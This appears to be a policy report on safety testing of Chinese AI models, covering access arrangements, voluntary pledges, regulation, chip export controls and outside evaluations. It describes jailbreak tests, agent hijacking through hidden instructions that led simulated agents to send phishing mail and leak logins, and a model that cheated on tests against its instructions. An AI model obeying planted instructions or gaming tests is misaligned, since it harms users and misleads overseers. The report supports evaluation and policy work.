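# Safety evaluation with Chinese AI developers: obstacles, the record of cooperation, and whether shared venues ease pressure to deny compute

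## Who tests AI models, and what compute denial means

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities, resists misuse and behaves as intended. Government institutes, companies and research groups run these tests mainly on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at a given time. They check, for example, whether a model can break into computer networks or is willing to help with a biological weapon. Nearly all frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, and the dangers cross borders, so each country has a reason to want the other's models tested well. But while the United States asks about the safety of Chinese models, it is also trying to slow their development by restricting China's access to compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that companies use to train and run AI models.

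### One test, from question to score

In mid-2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, tested whether GLM-5.2, a new model from the Beijing company Z.ai, would help someone who openly asked for help with a cyberattack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method.

The testers used 30 requests on subjects such as developing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much cyber work is innocent or criminal depending on who does it. The testers downloaded the model from the sharing site Hugging Face, installed it on their own servers, and checked the installation by reproducing two scores that Z.ai had published. They then gave the model each request in plain form, and again with a jailbreak, which is added text meant to make a model drop its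 refusals. For each model, CAISI used whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks worked best. Other AI models graded the answers, and the score is the share they marked "fully compliant", so a lower score is better.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. That score alone would give the wrong idea of the model, because it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved working step by step towards an exploit for a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with cyber offence when a request lacks openly malicious wording.

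Other tests measure what a model can do when as little as possible holds it back. There the raw score is a success rate, and CAISI combines success rates from many tests with a formula that psychologists developed for examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the values for the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and put it at 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That 460-point gap means the American model's odds of success on any given task are roughly fourteen times better. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro appeared level with American models about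 two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, which were fixed in advance and included unpublished tests, it matched one about eight months old. Such differences between a developer's results and an outside tester's are the usual argument for having someone other than the developer do the testing.

### What the tester is allowed to see

How much a test can find depends on the tester's access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists problems with testing only through the public interface. The developer's filters can hide what the model is able to do, query limits can leave too few answers for sound statistics, and the model is already on sale by the time anyone finds a problem.

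A developer can instead give testers a private interface before release, with safeguards off. It may switch off the classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers) or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. CAISI ran its capability tests of the American comparison models with outer safeguards such as classifiers disabled. The tester gets closer to seeing the most the model can do, but still sees only outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this "black-box" access as typical of current third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that it has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

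A tester who has a model's full weights, meaning its trained parameters, can watch its internal activity and retrain it to draw out abilities that questioning misses. This greater access also increases the developer's risk. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can be enough for an outsider to work out parts of its design. Between rivals, the tester also takes a risk, because the tests themselves are sensitive. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that evaluations for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities involve national-security information that could leak to the partner.

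Evaluators mostly don't need to negotiate with Chinese developers over weights, because almost all of those developers' models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) observe in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it without the developer's permission. The developer permanently loses the power to monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can strip out the safeguards, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but did not test a version with the safeguards removed, so its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

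Downloading a model's weights cannot fully replace cooperation with its developer, because it tells a foreign tester nothing about the training data or the developer's internal results and is impossible until the weights are released. The British and American institutes faced these limits in July 2026, when they examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, between its launch and the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the hosting arrangements allowed only a selection of cyber tests, and that the overall cyber score was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

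The downloads may not continue. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of its next model for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes China as moving towards a rule that its most capable models stay closed. Under such a rule, foreign testers would need permission, which they have mostly not needed so far.

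### The developers and the testing bodies

Four Chinese developers come up often in this report. DeepSeek shook financial markets in January 2025 with its R1 reasoning model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot makes Kimi. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019. It now does business as Z.ai, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public.

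In China, two state-linked bodies do much of the testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, runs the evaluation platform OpenCompass and wrote SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions on subjects that include help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, runs its own platform, Fangsheng. These descriptions come from *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Both bodies belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), and does not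 test models itself.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are the main government testers outside China. Both have dropped "safety" from their names. CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot license or block a model, and its agreements with American developers are voluntary, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains. The same analysis finds that Beijing also lacks an evaluator of frontier risks with clear authority. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips.

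In joint testing, bodies from two or more countries agree on a method and either run it together or compare results. The Kimi K3 assessment was a joint test of a Chinese model by two allied governments. If CAICT and CAISI each examined the same model without coordinating, that would be parallel testing, which doesn't require the two bodies to trust each other and does little to build trust between them.

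### Why chips, and how a licence works

A frontier model takes data, code, skilled people and compute. Data and code can be copied across a border in seconds, and people carry knowledge in their heads, but the chips that supply compute are physical objects. The best chips depend on very few firms. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. Compute denial is when a government uses its influence over those firms to keep the chips from a rival. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account, traces the American "choke point" effort to a package of rules in October 2022.

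How much compute denial achieves is disputed. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the controls have only delayed China's catching up and have pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently. Some chips also get past the controls. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that a White House official has said Moonshot obtained advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand.

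An American chip exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which specifies by technical characteristics which products need a licence for which destinations. If the chip needs one, the exporter applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, naming the buyer and the use, and the bureau approves the application, attaches conditions or refuses it. Officials can therefore allow more or fewer exports without a new law. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited exports to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI processors, but held back more advanced designs.

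The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government has judged to be acting against American security or foreign-policy interests. A supplier needs a licence to send them controlled goods, often including goods that it could ship freely to another Chinese firm. Zhipu is on the list. Americans can still download its models, which is how CAISI could test GLM-5.2. But the export rules also cover software and unpublished technical data, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out, so an American company might need a licence to give Zhipu a private set of test tools. In this way, a measure used to control chip exports can obstruct joint testing even if nobody in Beijing objects to it.

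### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has used both. In CSET's translation of a draft standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, the English title supplied by the Chinese authors uses "security", but the translator used "safety" in most of the text. In CSET's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), the translator judged "security" the better fit in nearly every case.

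In official usage, *anquan* covers political, military, economic and cultural security as well as social stability, according to Hellström's *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political terms. A model can therefore fail an *anquan* test by criticising the Communist Party as well as by explaining how to make a nerve agent. CAICT's Fangsheng platform checks "public order and morality" along with gender bias and violent content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of the state's approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". American testing has political content too, as CAISI's reports on Chinese models also measure how closely their answers follow the Party's positions.

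The practical danger is that two governments could sign an agreement on *anquan* testing that looks firmer than it is. One could test its models for weapons knowledge while the other screened its models for political content, and both would be complying with the agreement.

### Two causal claims

Arguments about working with Chinese developers tend to rest on one of two causal claims. One is that US chip controls make Chinese participants less willing to cooperate on safety evaluation, since few people take safety advice from someone who is trying to hold them back. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in Domino Theory, thinks a strategy of open denial "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". In *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, siliconranch grants that controls hamper engagement somewhat but replies that different institutions handle chip controls and safety evaluation, so a Chinese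 laboratory can resent Washington and still work with an independent testing group.

This claim would gain support if Chinese developers or institutes pulled out of tests, or shared less, soon after a new control and came back when Washington eased it. A contrast between firms would be stronger evidence, for instance if Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, turned away foreign testers whom similar unlisted companies let in. Cooperation that held steady or grew as the controls tightened would be evidence against the claim, as would reluctance that began before October 2022. Chinese officials want the controls lifted and have a motive to blame them either way, so conduct should count for more than statements. Some refusals also come from the American side. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to the company's Mythos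 model. Such refusals are not evidence about Chinese willingness to cooperate.

The other claim is that shared evaluation venues, where both sides test models or compare results, reduce the pressure on states to deny each other compute. The argument is that governments deny chips partly because they fear what a rival's models can do, and that reliable common tests would replace some of that fear with knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for the general idea. Under the treaty, states let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory to reduce uncertainty. But a government that restricts chips to stay ahead would still have that reason even if it knew more about its rival's safeguards. Test results may also give it new reasons, and Just Security proposes using them as evidence for restrictions on Chinese models.

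The claim that shared venues ease pressure to deny compute would gain support if a government relaxed a control, or dropped a planned one, and cited shared results or the other side's participation as grounds. Controls that tightened while a venue was working normally would count against it, as would officials using a venue's findings to argue for more controls. A loosening on its own is weak evidence, because governments now bargain over chip controls in trade talks. The controls were a sticking point in the US-China trade negotiations that Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes, and a licence that Washington grants in return for a commercial concession has nothing to do with safety tests.

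## What Chinese developers and regulators publish and promise about safety

Chinese companies have made two main sets of voluntary promises about testing their models. The British and South Korean governments announced the earlier set, the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had also approached other Chinese firms. A second Chinese developer, 01.AI, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

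### What the companies signed

The AI Seoul Summit (2024) commitments include red-teaming, in which a company's own staff and outsiders attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which capabilities they would treat as too dangerous and how they would respond if a model reached them. The promise of openness has a large exemption. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* explains that a company may withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive out of proportion to the public benefit, although it should still tell governments more.

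In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's domestic *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Huawei and Tencent but not Moonshot. They promise to red-team their models before each release or update and, for large models, to prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep that promise by checking that its medical chatbot gives sound advice, without checking whether the model could help a novice grow a pathogen.

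The signatories promise to describe their safety measures and to tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks, for instance in a service agreement. They don't promise to publish test results or to let outsiders run tests. Each company sets its own "realistic safety risk baselines", and the text doesn't commit anyone to stop at a particular level of danger.

Some of the Chinese text's wording is identical to that of the Seoul commitments, which Singer thinks directly inspired it. The main difference is that the Chinese text isn't built around red lines, as the Seoul commitments are. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to lift the economy. However, the Chinese text includes a promise about safety measures for open-source releases, which matters more for companies whose models anyone can download.

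In July 2025 CAICT presented an expanded version under CnAISDA's name, which the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) published in both languages. It adds a promise to assess how people could misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios" and a seventh commitment, to join international dialogues and share experience in identifying and assessing risks. Of the company pledges, the seventh commitment comes closest to offering cooperation on safety evaluation, though a company can share experience without giving foreign testers any access.

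AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Little can be concluded from that, because the text names the association's members as its initiators and does not list company signatories.

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, counts 22 signatories to the original commitments and 18 companies that disclosed in July 2025 how they were applying them. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them.

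### A Chinese framework with red lines

Also in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is much closer to the Seoul text's provisions for companies. Its red lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of human control over AI.

The framework sets two kinds of threshold: yellow lines, which give early warning that a model has a worrying ability, and red lines, which mark outcomes the developer must not allow. To classify a model, an assessor considers where it will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and whether it has the abilities needed to cause that harm. A model below both lines is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer adds safeguards and limits who can use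 the model. In the red zone, the developer suspends deployment or further development until it has reduced the risk.

AI Frontiers notes that the two organisations also applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models using Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Chinese and Western laboratories could therefore compare methods without first agreeing on what counts as a danger. But the framework doesn't bind commercial developers, and a research laboratory gives up little by writing a rule for suspending another company's product.

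### What regulators require before launch

The binding rules are mostly about other dangers. Before a company offers the Chinese public a generative AI service, it must assess the service's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment follows a 2024 standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which lists 31 risks under five headings:

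| Heading | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Calls to overthrow the state, separatism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Harm to privacy, reputation or health |
| Failings in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable medical answers |

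The company, or a testing body it hires, prepares at least 2,000 questions. There must be at least 50 for each risk under the first two headings, and the standard recommends 20 for each of the others. Assessors then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

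A company that fails this test can't launch its service, but a model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That rate may be tolerable for rude remarks, but not for working instructions for a nerve agent. The rules also cover only services. Chinese legal and industry experts write in *Science* that Chinese regulation exempts research and the open-sourcing of models, according to a summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A developer can therefore publish a model's weights online without the assessment it would need to launch a chatbot in China.

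Chinese regulators actively enforce their rules on AI. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a clean-up campaign and removed over six million pieces of illegal content. These figures show that Beijing can make AI companies obey when it wants to, but they are little evidence of whether it would use that power over dangerous capabilities.

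The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 published in September 2025, sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and wider effects on society. These include the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, the misuse of open-source models, and AI that escapes human control. The framework proposes grading risks by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale of deployment, and recommends technical and managerial measures for each type. It is guidance, and it doesn't set a measurable capability at which a developer must stop, which the Shanghai framework tries to do.

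Little of this appeared in TC260's next practical document, a guide to AI emergencies issued a week later. The guide sets four levels of severity, and Concordia AI gives large-scale misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest. It covers harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and tells companies to report serious incidents to regulators. It mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and doesn't mention loss of control.

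### Disclosure scores and model reports

Chinese developers get poor marks in the AI Safety Index, for which expert reviewers grade eight companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The criteria cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the winter 2025 edition, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C-plus, but Meta and xAI also got a D, so nationality explains only part of the gap.

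One of the index's indicators records whether a company signed the Seoul commitments, whether it published a safety framework and how far it has put the framework into practice. The institute judges implementation partly from the company's answers to a survey. A firm that tests carefully but publishes little and ignores foreign questionnaires would score badly, so the grades are better evidence about disclosure than about safety.

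The developers' own reports are mainly about performance, but DeepSeek added a safety evaluation to its R1 paper when *Nature* published it in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. The company rated the model's safety without its external filter as moderate, roughly level with an older OpenAI model, and found that the filter improved it considerably. People who download the weights don't get that filter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai described how it tried to stop GLM-5.3 from exploiting loopholes in its training tasks. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights because of the model's cyber abilities, which is more informative than most of the benchmark scores.

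CAICT's report lists Alibaba's compliance points as personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property. The same passage describes OpenAI's framework, which has risk levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAICT presents both as examples of good practice, but a company could do everything on Alibaba's list without measuring any of the capabilities that OpenAI's framework covers.

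### How Moonshot made a model worse at hacking

The most informative Chinese safety document of 2026 is part of a product announcement. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* is mostly about coding, 3D design and financial research, but the company also reported that it had deliberately weakened the model's hacking ability before releasing the weights.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

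It then measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker, with the usual defences switched on. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal.

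Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% on the same test, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%. The new training would have raised Moonshot's score by about 57 points. Removing data cut that gain by fewer than 10 points, or roughly a sixth, so the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

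However, the cut moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing what freely available models can do. The company also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been on sale for at least three months. This rule is weak because it depends on competitors. If every developer promises only to stay slightly behind the most dangerous model already available, the permitted level of danger rises with each release.

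Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since few developers report how a model would have performed without a safety measure. Outsiders can test the released weights but not the version that scored 90.5%, so they can't verify the size of the reduction. They also can't tell how easily someone could restore the lost skill by retraining the model on security data. Moonshot was also under pressure from Washington at the time, which gave it another reason to look responsible.

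### Common ground in 44 documents

Those examples come from a few prominent organisations. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares a broader sample of 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, collected in April 2024, including government policies, company white papers and papers announcing new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, so the study is a better guide to domestic priorities than a summit text.

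Researchers read the documents in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two authors then independently rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. They didn't calculate a statistical measure of agreement between coders.

The overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on telling users how a system works. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, adversarial testing and external auditing, and weak on risk assessments and disclosure. This is mixed news for joint testing, because both countries want developers to test their models but agree less on what developers should reveal afterwards.

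Siddiqui and colleagues found that both sides mention chemical and biological dangers, but that Chinese institutions tend to treat them as forbidden content. CAICT's benchmark originally put hazardous chemicals under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. A content test checks whether a model produces prohibited text, while a capability test of the American kind checks whether the model gets a would-be attacker further than an internet search would. A model could pass the content test by refusing a list of known questions and still fail the capability test. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard in 2024 but removed the reference from a later draft.

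The comparison is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive bodies, and many of those came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor has rescinded. The Chinese passages predate the company commitments and Framework 2.0. The study may therefore overstate agreement on the American side and understate Chinese interest in frontier risks.

### Serious concern or cheap talk

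People who take the Chinese texts seriously can cite statements by China's top leaders. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping telling a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries must refine measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to restrain AI development, collected statements that support its hopes, so the selection is one-sided. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records that a major Communist Party meeting in July 2024 had already called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI and treated the subject as a matter of national security.

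Voluntary pledges in China can also become law. Singer traces the country's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations and a pledge that the same industry alliance produced in 2019 and 2020. The industry ministry guides the alliance, so a company that signs one of its pledges has reason to think officials are watching. By July 2026, the state planning agency was talking about speeding up work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree.

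On a sceptical reading, signing a text with no thresholds, inspections or penalties commits a developer to little and pleases both Beijing and foreign customers. AI Frontiers concludes that Chinese policy puts development and economic growth ahead of frontier safety. The binding rules mainly protect the state's control over information, while warnings about weapons and loss of control appear mostly in speeches and guidance.

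The sceptics have a strong case on regulation up to 2026 but a weaker one on the developers. Moonshot gave up points on a test where a higher score would have impressed customers, and Z.ai delayed a release in a market where speed matters. Both companies accepted a commercial disadvantage for safety, and neither was responding to a rule about political content. Moonshot was not among the first signatories of the domestic pledge, so a signature is a poor guide to which companies will act.

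Even a detailed document can't establish that a company ran the tests it describes, or that it would obey its own red line if a profitable model crossed it. A developer that publishes nothing is also hard to judge. It may test for dangerous capabilities and report only to the Chinese government, in which case foreign readers would underestimate how much it tests. The pledges are also weak evidence on whether chip controls discourage cooperation. Chinese institutions added their promise of international cooperation in July 2025, almost three years after the October 2022 controls, so the controls had not stopped them from offering it. But an offer to share experience takes little effort, and a company that resented the controls could make it as easily as one that didn't.

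## Tests of Chinese models inside and outside China

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for particular models. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and nine of those had results at or before launch. The 857 probably include many small or outdated models that nobody would test for dangerous capabilities, and companies may test without publishing. Still, information about how Chinese models behave comes mostly from outside testers, who work separately and use their own questions and their own criteria for a bad answer.

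### Chinese results with the names removed

In July 2025 CAICT graded how safely 15 Chinese models handle programming work. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium and two high, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter. CAICT is a state body, and its medium or high risk grades for 11 of 15 leading domestic models show that it is not only promoting them.

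However, CAICT anonymises most of its results. Only four models received the two better grades, so at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high risk. Readers can't infer anything this way about DeepSeek's or Zhipu's models. CAICT recruits companies through the industry alliance that wrote the domestic safety pledge, and it may withhold names so that companies keep taking part. But without the names, hospitals and banks can't tell which high-risk models to avoid, and foreign testers can't repeat the tests.

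Some tests do name the model. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes, the text it writes before answering, touched on sensitive categories. They called this a new type of content security risk. Researchers at Peking University found that a harmless-looking phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could send R1 into reasoning that never stopped, which an attacker could use to waste computing power.

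For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The programme covers coding models, AI smartphones, software agents and the platforms on which companies build models, and includes a measure of how far AI can write code by itself. A certificate gives companies a reason to take part, but those that expect a poor grade can stay away. ChinAI also cites an interview in which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

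Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes results that a foreign institute would find more familiar. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the laboratory's yellow and red lines to named Chinese and foreign models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. These findings date from July 2025, and the cyber result in particular is a poor guide to 2026 models.

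Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with the laboratory, started a monitoring platform in November 2025 with about 50 models from Chinese, American and European companies. It covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. For each area, it measures what a model can do and how well it resists misuse, then combines the two into a risk index. This makes sense for a model offered only through a company's own service, but the index may understate the risk of an open-weight model, because a user who removes the safeguards keeps all of the capability.

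The industry ministry is also building a benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 one of the ministry's research centres invited companies and experts to help. The South China Morning Post lists six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The testers plan to combine human review with automated attacks that feed a model many unusual inputs. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard companies must already meet before launching a chatbot. If these are the same 31 risks, the new benchmark will test existing requirements more thoroughly but add little on weapons or loss of control.

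### From DeepSeek to Kimi at the American centre

CAISI, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, published its first major report on Chinese models in September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI's evaluation included tests of agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can act for its user, for example by reading and sending email. In a hijacking attack, someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read, hoping that it will follow them instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails,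 ran malware and handed over login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since it would be the same for rates of 12% and 1% as for 96% and 8%.

R1-0528 also responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI was more cautious in its own text and warned that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", as quoted by MeriTalk.

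CAISI's later results are more mixed. In July 2026 it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in a simulated office of emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers tried to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks by hiding instructions in three places. For each combination of task and hiding place, they tried 31 publicly known attacks on practice cases and used the most effective one in the real test. CAISI reports that none of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system to invent new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

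GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, where it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The testers graded willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a model that gave confident but useless instructions would have scored as badly as one that gave correct ones. The result is therefore good evidence that GLM-5.2's refusals are weak, but it doesn't reliably show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

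The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, also in July 2026, included a simulated attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI take this to mean that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulation was easier than attacking a well-run company because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the end that was built in deliberately.

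Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Its safeguards didn't block its attempts, but it couldn't run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

### Several testers examine GLM-5.3

At least four groups outside China have published tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. That is more scrutiny than most Chinese models get.

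CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own tests. They found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, and that simple attacks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product and campaigns for chip controls, so readers have reason to want independent confirmation.

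Japan's AI Safety Institute provided some of that confirmation. It measured the ability to develop attack code and found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also saw GLM-5.3 succeed in multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model violated its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers in separate tests. Such cheating is a safety problem in itself, and it also inflates capability scores if the tester doesn't notice.

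The testers agree on the model's hacking ability, but its safeguards are more open to dispute. Z.ai described several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. According to Baptista and Chen, critics reply that such protections become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

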